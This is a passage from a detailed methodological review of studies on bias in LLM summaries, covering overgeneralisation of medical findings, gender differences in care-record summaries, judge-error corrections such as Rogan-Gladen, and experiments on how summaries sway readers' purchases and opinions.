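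Asking for accuracy increased overgeneralisation in every model tested that way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy in the prompt may have made it more likely, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. They also warn that newer models overgeneralised more than older ones, but this refers to the models of March 2025, and ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, already did better than ChatGPT-4o.

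In one case, the original reported that a weekly dose of either 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It also reported that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It left out the dose, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index, so a doctor reading its version could miss all three.

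The study also lists much milder cases as overgeneralisations. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary kept the population and the comparison with non-surgical care, but changed "was" to "is".

The count for the four older models depends entirely on tense. With each prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. With the simple prompt, for example, both numbers are 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 41 for GPT-4 Turbo. Generic claims are in the present tense by definition, which helps explain the match. But the score therefore counts a change of tense the same as the omission of a drug's dose. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for the newer models.

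In *Generics in science communication* (2026), participants judged generic conclusions to apply more widely than past-tense ones, but also found them less credible. A summary that turns a past-tense conclusion into a generic one may therefore lead readers to think the finding applies more widely while trusting it slightly less, so the net effect on what they believe could be small.

### Summaries by doctors' colleagues

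For the 100 clinical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also used summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. These human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained a generalised conclusion. The summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did differ significantly from the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in model summaries as in human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

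The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread as nearly five times as many summaries. Odds are the number of summaries with a generalised conclusion divided by the number without one. If 20% of human summaries had such a conclusion, their odds would be 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives 1.21, which corresponds to about 55% of summaries. That would still be a large difference, but a little under three times as many. The gap between the two ratios can be much wider. In the paper, Llama 3.3 has 39 times the odds of the original abstracts, but the counts on medical abstracts are 89 for Llama 3.3 and 20 for the originals, or about 4.5 times as many.

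Combining the three models also hides how much they differ. The odds ratio compared with human writers was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The choice of human writers also matters. *Journal Watch* authors are specialists with little reason to exaggerate, and Peters and Chin-Yee note that a university press office might set a less demanding standard. But the study's comparison is the relevant one for a doctor who reads a chatbot's summary instead of *Journal Watch*.

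### The same care record for a man and a woman

Some kinds of bias can be judged without comparing models with human writers. If a model describes a man's illness more fully than a woman's when their records are otherwise identical, the difference is hard to defend even if human writers do the same. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used this idea to test summaries of social workers' notes about older people in London.

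The method is a counterfactual swap. The researcher changes one attribute in a text, leaves the rest alone, and compares what the model writes about each version. It rests on a definition called counterfactual fairness, which in simplified form is:

P(output = y | record x, woman) = P(output = y | record x, man), for every possible output y

In words, changing only the person's gender should leave the probability of every possible summary the same, apart from words such as "she" and "Mr". Rickman carried out the test as follows:

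1. He selected descriptions of people's care needs between 200 and 500 words long. He removed those that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as notes mentioning a mastectomy, and those about domestic violence.
2. Llama 3 corrected the spelling and punctuation of each text and then wrote a version with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man".
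3. A program compared the two versions and discarded any pair whose sentences or words did not match, ignoring gendered words. This left 617 pairs, of which 361 were originally about women.
4. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which gives 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries.

Of the four models, BART and T5 date from 2019, and Google's Gemma (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion) came out in 2024. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or individual words. BART and T5 showed some differences, and Gemma showed the most. The counts below are for Gemma, which wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender.

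| Term in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Gemma tended to write directly about men and indirectly about women. It would open by saying "Mr Smith has" a condition, but for Mrs Smith it would open with "The text describes" her needs. In one pair, the man had a "complex medical history", while the woman with the same diagnoses had only a "medical history". In another, Gemma named the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but called the same conditions "health complications" for the woman.

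The average differences are less striking than the examples. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women, and "complex" appears in fewer than one in twenty of the men's summaries. But care managers act on individual records, so a single missing diagnosis could matter to that person. Rickman also searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary added a condition that was not in the record. So the gap comes mainly from summaries leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing conditions for men.

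In a care record, negative language often describes the needs that entitle someone to help. Gemma's summaries were more negative about men, so measuring sentiment alone would have misleadingly suggested a bias against them. Rickman argues that women could instead lose out on services because of this difference. This is plausible, but the study does not measure any effect on care, because no care workers read the summaries or made decisions from them.

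### When any edit changes the answer

A swap test can also mislead if the model reacts to every small edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Without this control, the 14.9% rate could be mistaken for strong evidence of gender bias.

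They recommend comparing every swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. All five concerned more colourful language in the smaller of two models, and none involved gender. A null result here doesn't prove that a model ignores gender, because the medical samples were small and a paraphrase can also shift the meaning.

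Rickman had no paraphrase control, and his models ran with their normal randomness, so the summaries of a record's two versions would inevitably differ somewhat. This objection is weaker against his results than against a count of changed answers, because general sensitivity to wording should sometimes produce a fuller summary for the man and sometimes for the woman. Over thousands of summaries these differences should roughly cancel out, but Gemma's mostly went in the same direction. Both Gemma and Llama 3 also produced similar results on about 400 artificial case notes.

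Yang and colleagues show that checking which way a model's probabilities shift can reveal a bias that counting changed answers nearly misses. They asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the subject's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing the biography did. But making the subject a woman consistently lowered the odds of "professor", by about 40%. The model was usually so confident that even this shift rarely changed its answer.

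### What each comparison can find

To compare the tablet summary from the San Diego study with a human baseline, researchers would ask several people to reduce the same review to four sentences. If most of them dropped the praise, as the model did, the likely cause would be the length limit. If most kept it, the model would have a tendency of its own. Neither result would show whether the summary should include the praise, because people can share a bad habit. XSum has only one human summary per article, so it can't show how much people differ from one another.

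Checking claims against the source works without human summaries, and software can do it on a large scale. Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check the browser summaries sentence by sentence, and in an average summary the article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences. But this kind of check can't detect omissions. The tablet summary would get a perfect score, since everything in it is true. To find the missing praise, someone has to list what a summary of the review ought to keep, which requires the judgement about emphasis that the check was meant to make unnecessary. Peters and Chin-Yee avoid this problem by checking only whether a summary keeps the limits on a finding, which a careful summary of research should nearly always do.

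Swapping a detail that should make no difference, such as the customer's gender or the brand, would test whether the tablet summary depends on it. This test gives the clearest evidence of unequal treatment, but a model that drops the praise from every review would pass. Llama-3-8B changed the sentiment label of 14.5% of product reviews in the San Diego study, but Rickman found no gender difference in the same model's summaries of care records.

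## What classifier errors and the choice of baseline do to the measured share

A summary and its source can get different labels because the summary changed the tone or because the judge mislabelled one of the two texts. The framing-change fraction counts both cases as changes. Alessa and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled about 92% of test reviews correctly. Because the judge labels two texts in each pair and can mislabel either, an 8% error rate can produce false changes in well over 8% of pairs.

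### Changes a judge finds when nothing has changed

Suppose that every summary keeps the exact tone of its review. Suppose also that the judge's errors are independent, so that a mistake on the review makes a mistake on the summary neither more nor less likely. The labels will still differ in two cases:

- The judge gets one text right and the other wrong. This happens in 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 14.7% of pairs.
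- The judge gets both texts wrong, but in different ways. It gets both wrong in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.6% of pairs, and with two wrong labels to choose from, about half of these pairs differ, or 0.3%.

The total is 15.0%, which is calculated from the published accuracy and not reported by the study. On Amazon reviews, Llama-3-8B scored 14.5%, Llama-3.2-3B 14.9% and GPT-3.5-turbo 16.0%. If the judge's errors were independent, all three models could have received these scores while keeping the tone of nearly every review.

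At the other extreme, the judge makes the same errors on each review and its summary. For example, it may mislabel both a sarcastic review and its summary as praise, so the two labels match. If all errors coincide in this way, the judge reports no false changes and the floor is zero. If half of them coincide, the floor is about 8%.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses two properties of the test. Here, sensitivity is the share of real changes that the judge detects, and specificity is the share of unchanged pairs that it correctly leaves alone. The measured share adds false alarms to correct detections:

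measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, if 200 of 1,000 summaries really changed the tone, a judge with 90% sensitivity detects 180 of them. With 88% specificity, it also wrongly flags 12% of the other 800, or 96 summaries. It therefore reports 276 changes, or 27.6%. The formula recovers the true share: (0.276 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.88 − 1) = 0.156 / 0.78 = 20%.

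The correction cannot be computed if the judge reports a change equally often in changed and unchanged pairs, because the denominator is then zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that in this case the measured share contains no information about the true share.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that the measured share is too high when the true share is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when it is above that threshold. In the example, the threshold is 55%. Most published rates of changed tone are much lower, so judge error has probably inflated them.

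The table applies the correction to the San Diego results for reviews, under three assumptions about how often the judge's errors on a review and its summary coincide when the tone has not changed. In every column, the judge detects 92.5% of real changes, the rate that independent errors would imply.

| Model | Measured share | True share, errors independent | True share, half of errors coincide | True share, all errors coincide |
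|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 25% | 31% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 16% | 23% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 15% | 22% | 29% |

The assumption heavily affects each model's estimated share but affects the gaps between models much less. Phi-3 is 18.5 percentage points above GPT-3.5-turbo in the raw results and 20 to 24 points above it after correction. The study is therefore good evidence that Phi-3 changed the tone more often than GPT-3.5-turbo, but weak evidence that GPT-3.5-turbo changed it in one summary out of six.

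### What the direction of the changes adds

The judge should misclassify reviews about as often as summaries. If these errors were the only cause of the differences, shifts from positive to neutral would be about as common as shifts from neutral to positive. For GPT-3.5-turbo on reviews, the figures are 7.4% and 2.6%. Shifts from negative to neutral are also more common than the reverse (3.9% versus 0.5%), as are shifts from negative to positive (1.4% versus 0.2%).

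These three gaps add up to 9.4 percentage points. Errors that fall equally on reviews and summaries can't produce them, so at least about 9% of the summaries seem to have actually changed the tone. The same sum is 7.3 points for Llama-3-8B, 9.1 for Llama-3.2-3B and 26.1 for Phi-3. These sums are strong evidence against the "errors independent" column for the first three models in the table. But the calculation would fail if the judge tended to rate a short summary as more neutral than a long review in the same tone, and Alessa and colleagues did not test for that.

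The shifts are much closer to balanced on interviews. GPT-3.5-turbo's label changed in 24.8% of interviews, but the gaps between opposite shifts add up to only 3.6 points. A judge that labelled 86% of interviews and 86% of summaries correctly, with independent errors, would produce about as many label changes even if none of the true labels changed. The San Diego team did not report the judge's accuracy on interviews. The explanations from training do not account for the shifts from neutral to negative, and many of those shifts may be labelling errors.

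### What the 92% measures

Alessa and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy on a different task from the one it performed in the study. They asked it to predict a product's star rating from a customer's review, counted one or two stars as negative, three as neutral and four or five as positive, and compared the result with the customer's own rating. In the study, they told peer reviewers, the prompt was "Can you classify the framing of this text (Positive, Negative, Neutral)", with an instruction to answer only with the label. The prompt did not define framing and gave no instructions for a text that is half praise and half complaint.

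The star test could understate or overstate the judge's accuracy on tone. Customers sometimes give a product four stars and then mostly complain about it, and the test would count a correct reading of that text as an error. A single overall figure can also hide a weak category. If 80% of reviews have four or five stars, a judge that always answers "positive" will score 80%. Accuracy on the neutral label matters most here because most of the shifts on reviews end in neutral. The test also covered only 500 texts, so with sampling error alone, the true accuracy could be between about 90% and 94%. If the judge's errors are independent, the floor could be between roughly 11% and 19%.

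The browser study by Xia and colleagues has a similar problem. A small human check suggests that its two-label classifier was right 85% of the time. At that accuracy, if its errors were independent, the classifier would give different labels to 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of pairs whose true label hadn't changed. That is more than the 21.6% of pairs whose label changed in the study, so either the classifier's errors within a pair partly coincide or the human check understated its accuracy.

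To measure the floor instead of assuming it, researchers could have people pick or write pairs of texts with the same tone, one long and one short, then count how often the judge labels the two differently. The paraphrase control that Yang and colleagues recommend for gender swaps uses the same idea.

### How many human labels a correction needs

The correction needs human labels, so the judge may not save any work. In the example where 20% of summaries really change the tone, the judge labels 1,000 pairs. People label another 200, chosen at random, and the judge labels those too. The table shows four ways to estimate the share and the typical margin of error for each, at 95% confidence.

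| Method | Typical estimate | Margin of error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw count | 27.6% | ±2.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 20% | ±6.7 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 20% | ±5.5 |
| Human labels adjusted with the judge's | 20% | ±4.3 |

The raw count has the narrowest margin and is the only estimate that misses the true share. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is centred correctly, but here it is less precise than an estimate from the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same with real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models replied better. None of the seven model judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

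The last method in the table is a form of prediction-powered inference:

estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share in the large set − judge's share in the human-labelled set)

λ sets how much weight the judge's labels get, and its best value in this example is about 0.5. If the 200 pairs happen to contain unusually few changes, the judge's share on them will probably be low too, and the second term corrects for this. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the basic version, with λ fixed at 1, has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

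Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a different reason. It remains valid when the true share in the human-labelled set differs from the share in the texts under study, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference is generally not valid in that case. Rogan–Gladen therefore suits a team that has to reuse labels from another set of texts. A team that labels a random sample of its own summaries doesn't have this problem and should use prediction-powered inference, which is more precise.

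Reusing labels is risky too, because a judge may err more on one model's output than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology exam questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw count put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

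This happened because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect judgement. It was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Nobody has published J for tone judgements on each summariser in the San Diego study, so we don't know whether the judge was equally good on all six.

The human labels also contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that estimating a judge's error rates from imperfect labels measures its agreement with the annotator rather than its correctness. Tone has no answer key to check annotators against, as exam questions do, so several people need to label each text, and the study has to report how often they agree.

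### The jury weights in the framing benchmark

Pastorino and Moosavi did correct their counts, using the 320 summaries that experts had labelled. When their jury of three models called a summary framed, the experts agreed 77.8% of the time. When the jury called it not framed, the experts still considered it framed 16.3% of the time. Each summary therefore counts as 0.778 or 0.163 of a framed summary, and a system's framing rate is the average:

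framing rate = 0.163 + 0.615 × (share that the jury calls framed)

The published rate can only range from 16.3%, for a system whose summaries the jury never calls framed, to 77.8%, for one whose summaries it always calls framed. If two systems differ by 20 percentage points in the jury's labels, their published rates differ by 12.3 points.

The limits would do little harm if the weights were right for every system, but they can't be. The weights are predictive values, meaning the probability that a summary is framed given the jury's label, and these depend on how common framing is. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula, which for a positive label is:

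predictive value = sensitivity × true share / (sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share))

If a system rarely frames anything, most of the jury's positive labels for it will be false alarms, so 0.778 will be far too high. The published weights and kappa are consistent with a jury that has a sensitivity and specificity of about 81% each, on a sample in which about 45% of summaries are framed. The next table applies such a jury to three invented systems.

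| True framing rate | Share the jury calls framed | Rate with the benchmark's weights | Rate with Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 32% | 10% |
| 45% | 47% | 45% | 45% |
| 80% | 69% | 58% | 80% |

The weights are accurate for a system close to the average of the expert sample, but they pull the measured share for every other system towards that average. A true difference of 70 percentage points shrinks to about 27. The finding that large models frame political news more often than people do therefore looks stronger, since the real gap would be wider than the published one.

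The Rogan–Gladen correction also changes the human baselines. For human-written health and science summaries, the published rate of 31% corresponds to a jury share of about 24%, which the correction lowers to an estimated true rate of about 8%. For politics, the human rate would rise from 53% to about 66%. These figures are rough, because a small change in the assumed specificity moves the health figure by several points. But they suggest that BBC writers may frame health news much less often than the benchmark indicates.

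All of this assumes that the jury errs equally on every system and on human writers. Models wrote all 320 expert-labelled summaries, so nobody has checked how well the jury judges the human summaries that serve as the baseline. Expert labels on a few hundred human summaries would be the most useful addition to the benchmark.

Pastorino and Moosavi mention that the uncorrected results rank some mid-range systems slightly differently. The formula alone can't cause this, because it is a straight line with a positive slope and so preserves the order of any two systems. The shifts must come from rounding or from some step that the paper does not describe.

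A jury of three also offers less protection than it seems to, because judges often make the same mistakes. If three judges were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 84% of the time, but only 75% if they all made the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on sentence-pair tasks with 100 human annotations per item. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

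*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that in its main test, the majority vote of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. All three members of the framing jury are OpenAI models. Their kappa of 0.616 describes the jury as a whole, so having the same developer doesn't invalidate it, but the second and third votes may have added little.

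### What the primacy score depends on

The primacy score involves no model judge, but it depends on the team's rule-of-thumb margin of 0.05. We can estimate how much the choice of margin matters. For Llama-3-8B on reviews, the average gap between beginning and middle is 0.018, and the t-statistic in the replies is 28.3. Together they imply that the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.020 across the 1,000 summaries. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the score would vary with the margin like this:

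| Margin | Estimated primacy score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81% |
| 0.02 | 46% |
| 0.03 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 6% |
| 0.07 | 0.5% |

The published score at a margin of 0.05 is 7.0%, close to the estimate, so the curve is probably a fair approximation. The same summaries could therefore support the claim that models almost always favour the opening or that they almost never do, depending on the margin. The average gap of 0.018 is more informative than the score because it doesn't require a margin, though it is hard to say what a gap of that size means to a reader.

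The team's significance tests can be evidence that the summaries lean towards the opening, but not that the lean is important, because with 1,000 summaries and this much variation, even a gap of 0.002 would count as statistically significant.

Two reviewers objected that the score ignores the last third of the source. Alessa and colleagues answered that they left it out to keep primacy separate from recency, and that others could adapt the score to measure recency. The area chair suggested either doing that analysis or limiting the paper to primacy. In the published averages, for all six models and both kinds of text, summaries are about as similar to the end of the source as to the middle, or slightly less similar. This partly answers the question, since it shows that on average the models favour the opening over the rest of the source, rather than both ends over the middle.

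One of the team's experiments could have tested whether summaries draw more on openings only because openings contain more of what matters. The team shuffled the sentences of each text before Llama-3-8B summarised it, and the primacy score on reviews rose from 7.0% to 11.5%. But the paper defines the score using thirds of the source, which could mean either the shuffled text or the original. If it means the shuffled text, the model favours whatever comes first, since a shuffled opening is no more important than the rest. If it means the original, the model picks out the opening's content wherever it appears, which would be a strength. Scoring human summaries of the same reviews would also help, because if people scored about 7% too, there would be no primacy bias to correct.

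### What the peer reviewers objected to

The three reviewers gave the San Diego submission overall scores of 4, 3 and 2. The reviewer who gave it a 2 made the broadest objections, four of which concern what the percentages mean.

The reviewer's first objection was that summarising requires selection, so a change of emphasis may be sound editing. The reviewer added that the study treats changes of tone, changes of emphasis and factual errors as one kind of problem. The area chair called this lack of distinction the most important remaining concern. The distinction matters because a shop that summarises reviews needs to know about changes of tone, while a news service may care far more about invented facts.

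The second objection was the lack of a human comparison. The team conceded this but argued that what matters for an automated system is whether its biases are acceptable. That is a reasonable answer for a company choosing between a model's summary and no summary. But a human comparison would also have provided a baseline for the judge. If GPT-4o-mini found changed labels in 14% of careful human summaries, a model's 16% would be only two percentage points above the human rate.

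Third, the reviewer said that using one language model to judge others is like asking people to proofread their own writing. Alessa and colleagues replied that their judge was a different and more powerful model than those under test, and the most accurate of three candidates (92%, against 91% for GPT-4-turbo and 89% for GPT-3.5-turbo). The area chair did not share the basic concern, provided the team followed good practice and were open about it.

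The reply does not fully answer the objection. The reviewer worried that models share blind spots, but the accuracy test used only customers' reviews, so it could not reveal a blind spot for model-written text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on questions with right and wrong answers, model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo are both OpenAI models. If a judge and a summariser tend to classify the same wording as neutral, the judge might miss real changes, which would make the count too low.

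The reviewer's last objection was that nobody knows how much alteration does harm, and whether a rate of 10%, for example, would be acceptable. Alessa and colleagues agreed that the threshold is unknown and added their experiment on readers, which tests whether altered summaries can affect decisions but not how much alteration that takes. The framing-change fraction is poorly suited to finding a threshold because it measures the share of summaries that changed, not how much each one changed.

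### What a reported share has to state

Fiedler ends with a checklist for studies that use model judges, which asks for the judge's sensitivity and specificity and for confidence intervals that say which sources of chance they include. For a share of altered texts, readers need at least the following:

- The unit. The 26.42% average in the December version of the San Diego study, by Alessa and colleagues, covers 12,000 summaries but only about 2,000 source texts. Six summaries of the same review are not six independent observations.
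- The denominator. A share of all reviews and a share of the positive reviews answer different questions, and so does an average that gives every model equal weight.
- The reference text, which may be the full source, a human summary or another model's output.
- The judge's error, measured on the same task and the same kinds of text as in the study, and separately for each model if the study compares models.
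- The sampling error, including the uncertainty from the human labels used to check or correct the judge.

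## Experiments on readers of ordinary model summaries

Alessa and colleagues added their experiment on 70 readers after a peer reviewer said the paper's biggest problem was that it had no test on people. Other teams have run experiments on readers of product summaries, search overviews and short histories. Some of these experiments used text that a model wrote without being asked to take a side, while in others the researchers set the tone. The second kind is less direct evidence about ordinary output, but it shows how much weight readers give to a summary.

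### Reviews that became more positive

For the purchase experiment, Alessa and colleagues picked summaries in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The products included headsets, headlamps and radios. According to Live Science, participants said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading such a summary and 52.3% of the time after reading the original review. They would also pay 4.5% more after reading the summary.

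The abstract of the December version says that people were "32% more likely" to buy, and UC San Diego repeated this in its announcement. The figure should be 32 percentage points, the difference between purchase rates of 84% and 52% (31.4 points before rounding). The relative increase was 60%, calculated from the unrounded rates.

Published accounts differ on what participants had to decide. According to UC San Diego, people read either reviews or summaries and said whether they would buy the product. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* says they chose between two manufacturers' versions of a product, such as a kettle or a video doorbell, and that only one manufacturer's review had become more positive. ScienceBlog's account calls for some caution, because it also says that the models lean positive in general, which the counts by direction contradict.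 But a choice between two products would explain why the rate for original reviews is so close to 50%. In that case, the experiment measured which product people picked, and shoppers who could also buy neither might respond less.

A choice between two similar products would also explain why the effect on price was so small. On a $40 headlamp, 4.5% is $1.80. If two headlamps seem about equally good, a $1.80 difference in perceived value is enough to decide between them, so a slight change of opinion can change many choices.

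### How certain the 32 points are

Alessa and colleagues tested the difference in purchases with a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the text made no difference. They report a value of 78, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. But the test treats every choice as independent. With two groups of equal size and these purchase rates, a value of 78 requires about 690 choices, or roughly ten from each participant. Someone who likes buying gadgets tends to say yes to several, so ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from ten people.

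We can put limits on how much this matters, assuming that each participant saw only one kind of text:

- If all 690 choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, and the true difference would probably lie between 25 and 38 points.
- If each participant gave the same answer every time, the experiment would contain only 70 independent answers. The chi-squared value would fall to about 8, which is still significant (p ≈ 0.005), but the true difference could be anywhere from 11 to 52 points.

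The effect therefore has the same direction even in the worst case, but its size is much less certain than a value of 78 suggests. The price result doesn't have this problem, because the team analysed it with a mixed-effects model, which can account for repeated answers from the same person.

The choice of extreme, uncommon cases limits the result more than the statistics do. The experiment shows that a summary can change a reader's purchase decision when it reverses its source's verdict, but it doesn't estimate the effect of the more common summaries that turn mild praise into a neutral description.

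Besides differing in tone, the summaries were shorter and more polished than the customers' reviews, and either quality might make a product more appealing. A third group, given summaries that kept the original tone, would have separated the effect of tone from these other effects. If that group had also bought more often than the readers of the reviews, part of the 32 points would come from summarising itself.

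### When shoppers see the reviews as well

Shopping sites usually show the summary next to the reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people read both. They took Amazon's AI summaries for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, and edited each by hand into a positive and a negative version. The edits kept the structure and the product features but changed the judgements, so a "fast" autofocus became "slow".

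The 278 participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They first saw Amazon's product description, then either the summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. At each stage, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. Each participant saw every combination of positive and negative summaries and reviews across the four products.

On average, a summary moved the product rating by 0.64 points and the likelihood of buying by 0.61 points in the direction of its tone. The effect varied widely with tone and order. The table shows the shift in product rating for each combination, calculated from the team's regression coefficients for someone with an average earlier rating.

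| Summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that negative summaries influence readers more than positive ones, as earlier research found for reviews. Part of the gap may come from the rating scale. Product descriptions are written to sell, so many participants probably started with a good opinion, which left their ratings more room to fall than to rise. The regression adjusts for earlier ratings, but it assumes that a high starting point has the same effect on responses to positive and negative summaries, so it doesn't correct for this imbalance.

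Reviews influenced people about equally whether they came first or second, while summaries lost much of their influence when they came second. When the two disagreed, the reviews had the larger effect. Shoppers who read a misleading summary and then the reviews might therefore correct much of the error, but the San Diego experiment gave participants no chance to read the reviews after the summary. Many shoppers would not read them anyway. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that people are less likely to click on search results when an AI summary appears above them.

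Depending on the question and on whether the sources agreed, nearly half or more of the responses did not change after participants saw the summary. Participants also often misjudged its influence. After each product, they ranked the sources by helpfulness, and in about 28% of cases they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved their answer more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases. A company that asks its customers whether AI summaries influence them would probably underestimate the effect.

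The results of this experiment show that readers act on what they read in a summary, which must be true for a misleading summary to do harm. They don't measure induced bias in the strict sense, because someone who reads that a camera's autofocus is slow has a good reason to rate the camera lower than someone who reads that the autofocus is fast. The edited summaries were also more one-sided than Amazon's usual ones, as the team acknowledges.

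Neutral summaries could have a different effect, leading readers to misjudge how much other people disagree about a product without giving them a wrong opinion of the product itself. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of social media discussions led people to see polarised threads as balanced. Making a thread look balanced is closer to the change that models most often make to product reviews, which is to turn strong opinions into neutral ones.

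### Two histories by GPT-4o

The best test of latent bias on readers concerns history. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, recruited 1,912 people, sampled to match the US population on several characteristics. Each participant read about two events:

- **The Seattle General Strike** of February 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days.
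- **The Third World Liberation Front protests** of 1968, in which students demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. The protests led to the first Ethnic Studies departments.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read summaries from Wikipedia, and the other three each read a default, liberal or conservative version by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher, without giving it a political view. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions taken from survey data. All the summaries were factually accurate.

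Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events. The last column gives Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Readers can use it to compare results from different scales.

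| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

A shift of 0.10 is the same as one reader in ten moving a full step along the scale. Shu and colleagues describe the default result as a move from a moderate stance to leaning somewhat liberal, which makes the change sound larger than it is, because both averages are close to 3.5, halfway between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal". With no instruction to take a side, GPT-4o moved opinion about half as far as it did when prompted to be liberal, and about as far as it did when prompted to be conservative.

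### Why the default effect disappears within each group

When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. This doesn't necessarily contradict the overall result, because an effect is harder to detect in a smaller group.

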